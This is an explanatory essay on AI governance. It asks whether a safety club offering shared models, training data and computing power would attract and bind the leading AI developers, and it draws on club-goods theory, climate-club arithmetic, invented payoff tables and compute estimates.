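# Would a safety club built on shared models and data bind the most capable AI developers?

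## What a safety club is and whom it would have to bind

A safety club is a group whose members agree to keep certain safety rules for AI. In return, they get access to a pool of resources closed to outsiders, which includes models, training data, safety test results and sometimes computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched an early version called the "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and pass it on to its members. A country that wanted the technology would have to accept a regime of responsible development, which might include stricter AI regulation or limits on military use. The paper marks this part of the plan as speculative.

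An offer like that appeals most to those who have no advanced AI of their own, and Ho and colleagues intended the Collaborative partly to serve societies that cannot afford to develop it. But the greatest risks come from the few companies that train the most capable models. They largely use their own data and computing power they already control, so it is not obvious what they would gain from the pool. The Collaborative might even get its technology from them by contract, in which case a leading developer would be accepting rules in exchange for access to something it had sold to the club.

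A safety club would bind a leading developer if the developer joined and followed rules that changed what it would otherwise have done.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others from using them. To exclude people from a good is, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, to "draw a fence around it". A toll gate on a quiet road does this. A streetlight is a public good because any number of people can use its light, and whoever paid for it cannot stop them. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good because one more viewer takes nothing from the others, and the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

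Whether people can be excluded from a good can change. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good, since anyone with a receiver could tune in, until digital technology let broadcasters lock out people who had not paid. Laws can also exclude people, as CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* illustrates with patents and copyright.

Free-riding is enjoying a good while leaving the cost to others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gains nothing instead of losing 50. Sally reasons the same way, so nobody builds the station. But one party with enough at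 stake can supply a public good without a club. If Bob valued the station at 200, he would build it alone and still come out 50 ahead.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) applied this framework to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The public good they analyse is an outcome, namely AI systems that people can control and fewer catastrophes. A country that spent nothing on safety would enjoy that outcome as much as one that spent a great deal. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and states to invest too little. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, finds the same imbalance in preparations for when prevention fails. Blomquist and colleagues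 allow that a great power, like the richer Bob, might set and enforce safety standards purely for its own sake and benefit everyone else, although acting alone could also feed a race.

The means of producing safety are easier to withhold from outsiders. Test results, records of attacks on models, evaluation tools and access to a model can serve many users at once, and their holders can refuse to share them. That makes them club goods, and a safety club's pool would have to consist mainly of them. Computing power fits less well, because a chip can't run one member's job while it is running another's, so members would have to ration it. Research findings are hard to keep within a club. Blomquist and colleagues point out that intellectual property law may restrict a new safety technique for a while, but that such techniques end up influencing practice across a field in which people habitually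 post papers and code in the open. A club would have to keep adding new findings to its pool for the research to remain a reason to join.

Even protection from harm is not wholly a public good. CORE Econ gives the example of polio, which threatened everyone until a vaccine made it possible to protect particular people. AI has rough equivalents. Ho and colleagues imagined the Collaborative using its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure and detect disinformation campaigns, and a club could do that for its members first.

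Safety work and capability work overlap, which complicates decisions about what to share. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety tools, such as testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms, can be separated from work that makes models more capable. They do not think this is possible for research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) or for improvements in reliability, which also make a product better. Presumably, work that improves a developer's product is what it would most like to receive and what its competitors in the club would be least willing to share.

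How much it matters if one company stays out of the club depends on the kind of safety. A breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified, needs to happen only once, and a club could achieve it without any particular developer. Preventing accidents is more like disease control, where an outbreak in one place threatens the rest. Blomquist and colleagues call this the weakest-link case. In that case, being careful gives club members limited protection as long as a careless developer with a very capable model stays out.

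### The leading developers in December 2026

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five companies and company divisions at the frontier: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each uses for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

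| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
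| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. The figures are a year old, and the current ones are surely higher. OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company committed roughly $50 billion to computing power for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

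The last column matters for a club because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* traces almost all of it to cloud providers. The two companies do own their models and much of the data and know-how behind them, and they hold contracts for the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used some 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five leaders together probably used less than half. In principle, then, a coalition of governments and cloud providers could assemble more computing power than any one leader has. The public pools that exist so far serve a different purpose, which is to give broad access to publicly funded capacity. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's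 EuroHPC as examples.

Ranking developers by capability gives a similar list, but the order changes more. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google. That ranking predates Google's Gemini 4 models, the latest of which came out on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis. A club that chose its necessary members in September would have been relying on an outdated ranking by Christmas.

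All five companies in the table are American or have American parents. The United States is therefore their home state, meaning the one whose law and government they chiefly answer to, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain has some power over it. The nearest foreign competitors are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

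### Companies or states as members

A safety club's members can be companies or states. The closest thing to a company club is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, which looks quite unlike the Collaborative. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists three conditions for entry: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum thus excludes those without that ability, whom a shared model would attract. Its *Membership* page, as it stood in 2025, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These include four of the five leading developers, but not the fifth, SpaceXAI, which was then still xAI.

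The Forum's pool contains neither models nor training data. Under an agreement of March 2025, members exchange information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), about attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and about capabilities that could do large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons. They share this information in confidence and within the limits antitrust law sets on cooperation between competitors. The Forum also makes some of what it learns public. In testimony in June 2026, its head described both a public website and a private channel (Meserole, 2026), so the Forum supplies both a public good and a club good. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, it plans to try sharing with companies that are not members, beginning with other frontier developers. This would probably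 be good for safety, but it would also give those companies one less reason to join.

Clubs of states exist mostly as proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out one of the more detailed, a US-led partnership of allied states that would jointly buy a world-leading computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Users in the member states could reach the model through a central service, or the partnership could give the model itself to licensed companies in each member state, which would adapt it and sell access at home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a looser grouping, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their AI policies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises this proposal for neglecting the nuclear age's lessons about international institutions.

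States that form a club make promises to one another, and those promises don't directly bind companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the club's two ways to reach a company is through its home state, which can turn the club's rules into domestic law or press the company to follow them. The US government already deals directly with the leading developers. In September 2026, five of them (with Google and SpaceX signing for their AI divisions) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Still, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported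 that by early December the six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the month. A club without the United States would have no comparable arrangement to build on.

The club would have to rely on access to its members' markets. Ho and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Members of an AI club could likewise refuse AI from uncertified countries. The pressure on a developer would depend on how much it earns in members' markets, and the rule would affect every developer in an uncertified country, including careful ones. Ho and colleagues also saw a drawback to starting small. Like-minded states can agree on rules faster, but it may then be harder to bring in countries that were absent, and the most important countries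 to include are those with the leading AI companies.

### Joining, staying and changing conduct

A leading developer will join only if it expects to be at least as well off inside the club as outside, which economists call the participation condition. If the members become more careful and catastrophes become rarer, an outsider benefits without joining, and it may also win customers from members whose rules slow them down. Where the members are states, the developer's home state makes this comparison for itself, and what suits the government may not suit its companies.

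A developer that joins the club may later leave, and what it loses by leaving depends on how the club shares its models and data. If the club provides access to a model over the internet, it can cut off a former member the same day. If it has handed over the model itself, a dataset, or a file of known jailbreaks, the former member still has the copy, and the club can withhold only what it adds to the pool later. A member that has already copied what it wanted therefore has less to lose by leaving.

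A developer could also join, stay for years and behave as it would have anyway. The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to have safety reviews that may lead them to delay or suspend the release of a model. For a company that already had such reviews, agreeing to this condition changed nothing about its releases. Judging whether a rule binds requires some idea of what the company would have done without it, which a list of members does not provide. Stricter rules can also reduce membership. For this reason, *The AI regulator's dilemma*, a simple model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats joining and following the rules as separate choices. In the model, a larger fine deters cheating but may keep developers from joining, while better detection deters cheating without driving them away.

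## When a developer gains by joining

A developer deciding whether to join a club has to weigh what it would get against what it would give up. The economic theory of clubs began with a simpler version of this comparison. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan complained that economists had theories for goods that one person consumes alone and goods that everyone shares, but no general theory of the goods in between. He wanted one that would include how to find the best number of people to share a good.

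### Sharing a swimming pool

Buchanan's best-known example is a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' fees but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 10,000 a year, split equally among members, and each member's presence reduces every other member's enjoyment by an amount worth 4 a year. With 25 members, each pays 400 and loses 96 to crowding, for a total of 496. With 100 members, each pays 100 and loses 396, for the same total. The best size is 50, where the total is 396. Beyond that, the others lose more to crowding from each newcomer than they save in fees.

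The members also choose how big a pool to build. They have to decide the size of the pool and the number of members at the same time, because a bigger pool has room for more swimmers and a bigger membership can afford a bigger pool.

A club works only if it can exclude people who haven't paid. *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), a history of club theory, quotes Buchanan's description of it as a theory of "optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". Buchanan thought people would hesitate to share costs if they expected others to get in free, and that flexible property law could make exclusion possible almost anywhere, even for a lighthouse. He also expected small groups to cooperate more readily than large ones, because each member knows the others will react to his or her actions. That is mildly encouraging for a safety club that needs only a handful of developers.

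Later work widened the definition. Todd Sandler and John Tschirhart's 1980 survey, quoted in Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs*, defines a club as "a voluntary group deriving mutual benefit from sharing" any of several things, including production costs, a good that the group can keep from outsiders, and the members' own characteristics. The last covers cases where people join to be with the other members. A learned society might do well to pay a famous scholar to join, because the other members gain more from the scholar's presence than they lose from the extra crowding.

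Crowding matters less in a safety club, because members would have to ration only computing power. *Clubland Revisited*, an early working paper from Louvain, showed that the best club size Buchanan described often doesn't exist. Suppose a facility gets better as it gets bigger, and doubling its size doubles the cost of building it. If the club doubles both the facility and the membership, each member pays the same, has the same amount of space and enjoys a better facility, so the club should keep growing. A telephone network should also keep growing as long as its capacity keeps up, because each new subscriber gives the others one more person to call.

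Members who share models and data have no reason of their own to turn anyone away. A safety club would still have to exclude developers that reject its rules, since the threat of exclusion is what gets outsiders to accept them. That threat is harder to believe than one from a full swimming club, whose members want to avoid crowding. Competition can have an effect similar to crowding, though. If two companies sell to the same customers, a dataset that both hold may be worth less to each than it would be to a sole owner.

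### Four conditions for a successful club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) draws on this theory to set out four conditions for a successful club. The members must share something like a public good. Each member must be better off for joining, even after counting its dues. The members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. And the membership must be stable, meaning that no member wants to leave. In the international trade system, for example, a country's dues are its own low trade barriers, and in return it can sell in the other members' markets.

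Members of a safety club would have to follow its rules and contribute to the shared pool. A developer gains by joining only if the benefits it receives outweigh those burdens. This condition is hard to meet because it applies to each member separately, so a club could do a lot of good overall and still leave the company it most needs worse off.

The third condition covers both exclusion and penalties. Members can take away only what the pool would have been worth to a developer if they exclude it, but they can take away more if they penalise it. Nordhaus calls a penalty external when it comes from some other relationship, as when countries that protect whales put a duty on imports from a country that doesn't.

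Nordhaus wants external penalties because agreements to supply a public good tend to stay small without them. Simple arithmetic reproduces his result. Suppose each country gains 1 from every ton of emissions that anyone cuts, and cutting *a* tons costs a country *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 ton. A coalition of *m* countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts *m* tons and has a net gain of *m*²/2. A member that leaves gains (*m* − 1)² from the remaining members' cuts, plus a net ½ from the 1 ton it still cuts.

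| Members before anyone leaves | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

In a club of four or more, a member gains by leaving. Nordhaus finds that ten identical countries would form five separate pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

By the same arithmetic, a bare promise of mutual caution on AI might hold two or three developers together. They would be a larger share of the leading developers than two or three countries are of the world's, but in the weakest-link case of accidents, most of the danger could remain. The club would need the pool and the penalties to bring in the others.

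### The participation condition

The members of Buchanan's basic club have the same tastes and resources. Economists later dropped that assumption, and Sandler and Tschirhart's *Club theory* (1997) counts clubs with unlike members among the main advances in the field. *Clubland Revisited* gives the example of a keen golfer who wants an empty fairway and someone who took up golf on doctor's orders and wants company at the bar. No single membership size suits them both. Developers would differ similarly, with the weaker ones wanting a shared model and the strongest perhaps wanting only a confidential channel for warnings.

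Buchanan noticed that resources matter too. He wrote that middle- and low-income communities organise shared swimming pools, while people in rich communities own theirs privately. A household with its own pool gains little from a share in another.

For a developer, the participation condition can be written as a sum. It joins if

B + A − C − L + T ≥ 0.

B is the developer's gain from substitute assets, which are shared resources, such as another general-purpose model, that do the same job as something it already owns. A is its gain from complementary assets, which add to what it owns and which it could not easily produce alone, such as a record of attacks on other companies' models. C is the cost of following the safety rules. L is the developer's loss from letting rivals use its assets. T is any penalty on outsiders that it avoids by joining.

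The sum leaves out the benefit of other companies' caution because outsiders enjoy it too. But if some members would drop the rules unless this developer joined, the developer gains the benefit of their caution by joining, so that benefit belongs in A. In Nordhaus's model, the same effect keeps pairs of countries in a coalition, because those who remain cut emissions less after one leaves.

As a developer becomes more capable, most of the terms give it less reason to join. B falls because less of what the pool offers improves on what the developer already has. C tends to rise because safety rules usually weigh most on the most capable models, and a month's delay costs more when the delayed product would have earned more. Some costs are harder on small companies, though, since a small company may need nearly as large a compliance team as a big one. L rises because the developer has more worth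 copying.

### Three developers and a pool

In an invented example, three developers have their own stocks of models and data, worth 100, 60 and 30, and the club's pool is worth 70. B is the amount by which the pool exceeds a developer's own stock, or zero if it doesn't. A is 5 for everyone, C is a tenth of the developer's stock, and L is 6 for the leader and zero for the other two. Outsiders face no penalty yet.

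| Developer | Own stock | B | A | C | L | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 | −11 |
| Second | 60 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | +9 |
| Third | 30 | 40 | 5 | 3 | 0 | +42 |

The weakest developer gains most by joining and the leader loses, so the club attracts the two companies whose conduct matters less. The members would need a penalty T of more than 11 to bring the leader in.

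If the leader joined and contributed its stock, the pool would rise to 100. The second developer's gain would rise from 9 to 39 and the third's from 42 to 72. The leader's figure would stay at −11, because it would already own everything added to the pool.

The other two would then gain 60 between them, while the leader would lose 11. If they paid the leader 20 to join, all three would come out ahead. This is close to Buchanan's theory, in which, as Marciano explains, each member should pay according to what membership is worth to them. Because the leader loses by joining, its fee should be negative. The compensation need not be money. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power might care more about chips, electricity or access to a market, which states are better placed to offer than rival developers are.

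### What would change the leader's answer

Lighter rules would not be enough. Even with no rules, the leader would lose 1, because L is larger than A. If the club protected the leader's assets perfectly, so that L fell to zero, but kept its rules, the leader would lose 5. If the club also halved the cost of the rules, the leader would break even, but the club would have given up a good part of its purpose.

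With more complementary assets, the leader would gain by joining once A passes 16, even under the same rules and leakage. A might also grow with capability instead of being the same for every developer. If it were a fifth of each developer's stock, the leader would get 20 from it and gain 4 overall by joining. This is plausible for some kinds of security information. Thieves presumably try hardest to steal the best model, so its owner has the most use for other companies' records of attempted thefts.

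The example also treats each developer's assets as a single quantity, so that a stock of 100 contains everything in a pool of 70. This is a fair approximation for finished models, since a weaker general-purpose model adds little for the owner of a stronger one. It is less fair for data, because two datasets of equal size can cover different languages or sciences, and a follower may hold records that the leader lacks. If the followers' data raised the combined pool to 115, the leader's B would be 15 and the leader would gain 4 by joining, while at 111 it would break even.

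The order of the leading developers can change within months, so a company that expects to fall behind may also want the pool as insurance. Suppose the leader thinks it is equally likely to keep its place next year or swap places with the second developer. If both are in the club, the leader's expected gain for that year is +14, the average of −11 if it keeps its place and +39 if it falls to second. But that average assumes the new leader stays in the club after overtaking, even though it would then be 11 better off outside. Without a penalty or a binding contract, neither company has much reason to count on the other to stay.

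### Where the strongest companies build their factories

Companies face a similar decision when they choose where to build a factory. A place with many factories in the same industry has trained workers, specialised suppliers and neighbours to learn from, but those neighbours can also learn from the newcomer. Shaver and Flyer (2000), in *Agglomeration economies, firm heterogeneity, and foreign direct investment in the United States*, argued that the companies with the best technology, staff and suppliers gain little from moving to such a place and strengthen their competitors by doing so, while the weakest companies have much to gain and little to lose. Such places should therefore mostly attract the companies with the least to contribute, a problem known as adverse selection. Shaver and Flyer found support for this in data on where foreign companies built new manufacturing plants in the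 United States and which of those plants survived.

Studies of this kind mostly had to judge a company's strength by its size or research spending. *Does Industry Agglomeration Attract Productive Firms?* (Belderbos, Fukao and colleagues, 2025) uses better data, on 883 new plants that Japanese companies opened between 2002 and 2008. Each company already had at least two plants in the industry, so its productivity before the move was known. The less productive half chose places with more of their own industry around them. Among companies that sold only in Japan, those places had nearly three times as much local output from the same industry as the places the more productive half chose (a gap of about 1.05 on a logarithmic scale). Among exporters, the gap was much smaller and could easily have been chance, though there were only 136 exporters' plants.

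Belderbos and colleagues attribute the contrast to rivalry. A strong newcomer loses sales when neighbours that sell to the same customers learn from it, but neighbours that sell elsewhere can learn from it without doing much harm. The leading AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so they are in the same position as the domestic companies. L would be smaller in a club whose other members were hospitals, banks or government laboratories, which have useful data and don't sell frontier models.

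The effect is easy to exaggerate. Even the more productive domestic companies chose places with somewhat more of their industry than average. According to a column on the same research for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, companies began to avoid clusters at about 1.4 times their industry's average productivity, and the avoidance became statistically significant only at 2.5 times. Probably few companies in the sample were that far ahead. The leading AI developers may be that far ahead of most possible members of a club, but not of one another.

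By contrast, Baldwin and Okubo's model in *Heterogeneous Firms, Agglomeration and Economic Geography* (2005) predicts that moving to the larger region is most attractive to the most productive companies. One reason economists give is that an efficient company gets more out of specialised suppliers, which corresponds to an A that grows with capability. Belderbos and colleagues note that tests have found little support for the model's prediction.

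I would apply the factory evidence only to L. A company can't easily stop its neighbours from hiring its engineers, whereas a club can decide item by item what goes into the pool. Moving to an industrial district also doesn't oblige anyone to delay a product, so these studies provide no evidence about C.

### Tipping

Each company's decision changes what the others would gain by joining, an effect the analysis so far has left out by holding the rest of the club fixed. If each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, a club that passes a certain size keeps growing without further effort. This is called tipping, and telephone networks grew partly in this way.

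In a safety club, tipping could work through the pool or through the penalty. Tipping through the pool has to start with the leader joining. Suppose the example also has a fourth developer with a stock of 80, for which L is zero. While the leader is out, the pool has nothing better than what this developer owns. It would get 5 from complementary assets but give up 8 by following the rules, so it stays out. Once the leader's stock is in the pool, B is 20 and the fourth developer gains 17 by joining. If the leader then left and took its assets with it, the fourth developer would have reason to leave too. However many followers join, the leader gets no comparable gain unless they bring something it lacks.

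A penalty on outsiders can bring in the leader once weaker developers have joined. Suppose each member closes part of its market to outsiders, and the leader loses 4 per member by staying out. With the second and third developers in the club, T is 8 and the leader is still 3 better off outside. One more member raises T to 12, and the leader joins. That member needs customers the leader doesn't want to lose, but it doesn't need to be good at AI. This is an argument for including states, since they can close whole markets. Nordhaus's climate club applies this kind of pressure through a tariff on imports from non-members.

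The club's public-good side has the opposite effect. In the climate coalition calculation above, each new member made leaving more tempting because the coalition required deeper cuts as it grew. A safety club that tightened its rules with every new member would have the same problem, because C would rise just as T began to have an effect. Nordhaus's proposal avoids this by setting the carbon price before countries decide whether to join. A safety club could likewise set its rules before it recruits, at a level the leader can be brought to accept, and delay any tightening until the leader has more to lose by leaving.

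## What shared models and data are worth to a leading developer

The three invented developers each had a single stock of assets, and the leader stayed out because it already owned everything in the pool. A real pool could hold anything from a finished model to a list of this month's jailbreaks, and a company with no use for the model might badly want the list. The model's value is the easiest to estimate, because anyone can already download models slightly worse than the best.

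### Models and their weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, such as by removing its safeguards. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models give a rough idea of what a shared model would be worth. The leading developers keep the weights of their best models private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on an index from Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's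 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

On a different general index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). All these figures compare public releases. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag that matters to a leading developer is probably longer.

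The lag also grows while a model stays the same. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If a club released a new model every six months, each starting two months behind, the model its members used would be about five months behind on average.

A shared model that is three months behind the newest closed model is worth much more to a customer than to a leading developer. Suppose an insurer wants to automate 100 kinds of office task. The newest closed model can do 90 of them, and a model from three months ago can do 80. The insurer has no model of its own, so a shared model of that age lets it automate 80 kinds of task it couldn't before. The developer of the newest model gains nothing, since its own model can already do those 80 and it presumably still has the model it was selling three months ago.

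The leader also earns most of its margin on the other 10, because several companies can sell the first 80, which pushes their price down. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the model's release that it costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The newsletter Interconnects similarly reports that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a task, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people keep paying for them. In an earlier example from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the firm's combined score by December 2024, at 94.1 to 95.5. But GPT-4o was seven months old by then, and OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

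The order isn't always so clear. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its main index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. A leading developer that had temporarily fallen behind might have found a use for it. But no leading developer needed a club to get it, because Moonshot published the weights less than two weeks later.

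This is also a problem for the club's weaker members. They can download Kimi for free, so a shared model is worth something to them only if it is better than the best free one. On Raschka's figures, the club's model would have to be less than about three months behind the frontier to attract anybody. A government that refuses to use Chinese models would compare it with Ergo instead, so for that government the club's model could be up to about six months behind.

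A leading developer would risk a lot by putting its own model into the pool. A rival with the weights could run the model on its own chips and study it at leisure. Access over the internet would reveal less, but a rival could still train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are worried enough about Chinese competitors doing this through their ordinary services that they have started sharing information on how to detect it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Leaders that have given outsiders restricted access to their strongest models have chosen those outsiders themselves.

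### Training data

Most of the data behind frontier models is on the public internet, and every leading developer has already collected it. Examples that experts write, label and correct are more expensive, and leading developers pay for them privately on a huge scale. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries split the cost of this work, which would save money for countries starting with little. For a leading developer, a shared set of labelled examples would mostly be a substitute for data it already buys, though it might cover a language or trade the developer has neglected.

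Leaders also have data that no pool is likely to contain. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may be able to keep training their models directly on feedback from their users, and so pull ahead of open-weight developers. A leader would be unlikely to contribute that feedback, because it would be giving away an advantage and often its customers' private conversations. Even a list of the expert examples it had bought would show rivals which skills it was working on.

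Hospital records, genetic data and unpublished experiments are more promising. Privacy law, consent forms or secrecy keep them off the web, and a leading developer can't produce them by buying more chips, so they are complementary assets. Mostly hospitals, universities and government laboratories hold them, so the developer would strengthen few rivals by joining a club with these institutions.

Federated learning would let the holders contribute their data without handing it over. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Abecassis and colleagues cite a Franco-British collaboration that has been working on this. The method would help a club deal with members who copy what they want and leave, since a former member would keep what its model had learned but lose access to new records.

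It is hard to say how much a leading developer would give up for such data. Health records, for example, could matter a great deal for a medical product but very little for a coding assistant. A hospital group or ministry can also sell access on its own, without asking the buyer to delay a release.

### Computing power

A developer gains nothing from a second copy of a dataset, but a second chip does as much work as the first. The value of shared computing power therefore doesn't depend on how much a developer already owns. A leading developer can always use more, so shared computing power is worth about its market price.

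A leader would get only a share of the pool, which would add little to the computing power it already has. At the end of 2025, the five leaders were each using between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a club that offered one of them 20,000 more would be adding between 1 and 3 percent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees shared computing power mainly as a way to support smaller laboratories and to keep safety tests from losing out when chips are short. Those are good reasons to build a pool, but they don't give a leader much reason to accept rules in return.

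A leading developer that ran its work on the club's machines would reveal little to other developers. But it would have to trust whoever operated the machines, because an operator with physical access might copy or tamper with a model.

### The Oxford blueprint

The plan by Abecassis and colleagues is the most concrete proposal for combining these elements. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They would train models jointly and probably license them to the members. Abecassis and colleagues think this partnership could feasibly produce frontier models.

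For computing power, they count mainly on Europe. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. EU commitments come to over €20 billion. Their cost projections, in billions of dollars, extend past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
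| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but each covers only one training run or one cluster, and Abecassis and colleagues note that a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, nearly nine times the projected cost of that year's leading cluster, although some of that money goes on serving customers. The projections may also be too low. According to the blueprint's notes, Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 to 10 billion by 2026, between four and nine times the figure in the table.

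The partnership would also trail OpenAI in chips. If each of the 500,000 chips in the gigafactories did the work of two and a half H100s, roughly what Nvidia's Blackwell generation manages, they would supply 1.25 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI was already using more than that two years before the gigafactories are due to be finished. Worldwide, the capacity added each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nearly all the partnership's chips would also have to come from American companies, so the United States, where the leading developers are based, could hold the project up.

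Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending. They want to make a few well-chosen technical bets, and cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money. Those companies are a reasonable precedent for getting close. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out. A partnership that did as well would have a model about as good as the free models.

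The club could still be worth building. Abecassis and colleagues argue that open-weight models may become scarce, because security agencies will press developers not to release dangerous ones, and that a country relying on foreign models can be cut off. A guaranteed supply of models is valuable to a government without a leading developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have one.

The partnership could affect the leaders more by recruiting their researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the blueprint proposes to "call home" many of them. The count includes people who left long ago and built careers in California, so it overstates how many might move. If many did, the leaders would face a new competitor, and joining the club wouldn't bring their researchers back.

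Abecassis and colleagues see an unmet demand for AI reliable enough for industries that can't tolerate errors, and think the partnership could specialise in it. That could produce something a leading developer lacks, since a method that made any model more trustworthy would complement even the best one. But nobody has that method yet. The blueprint also treats responsible development as a goal for the partnership's own models and a way to recruit researchers, and doesn't make access to the partnership's work depend on how outside companies behave.

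### The Genesis Mission

The United States has its own pool, and leading developers have joined it. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI models on one platform for research. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

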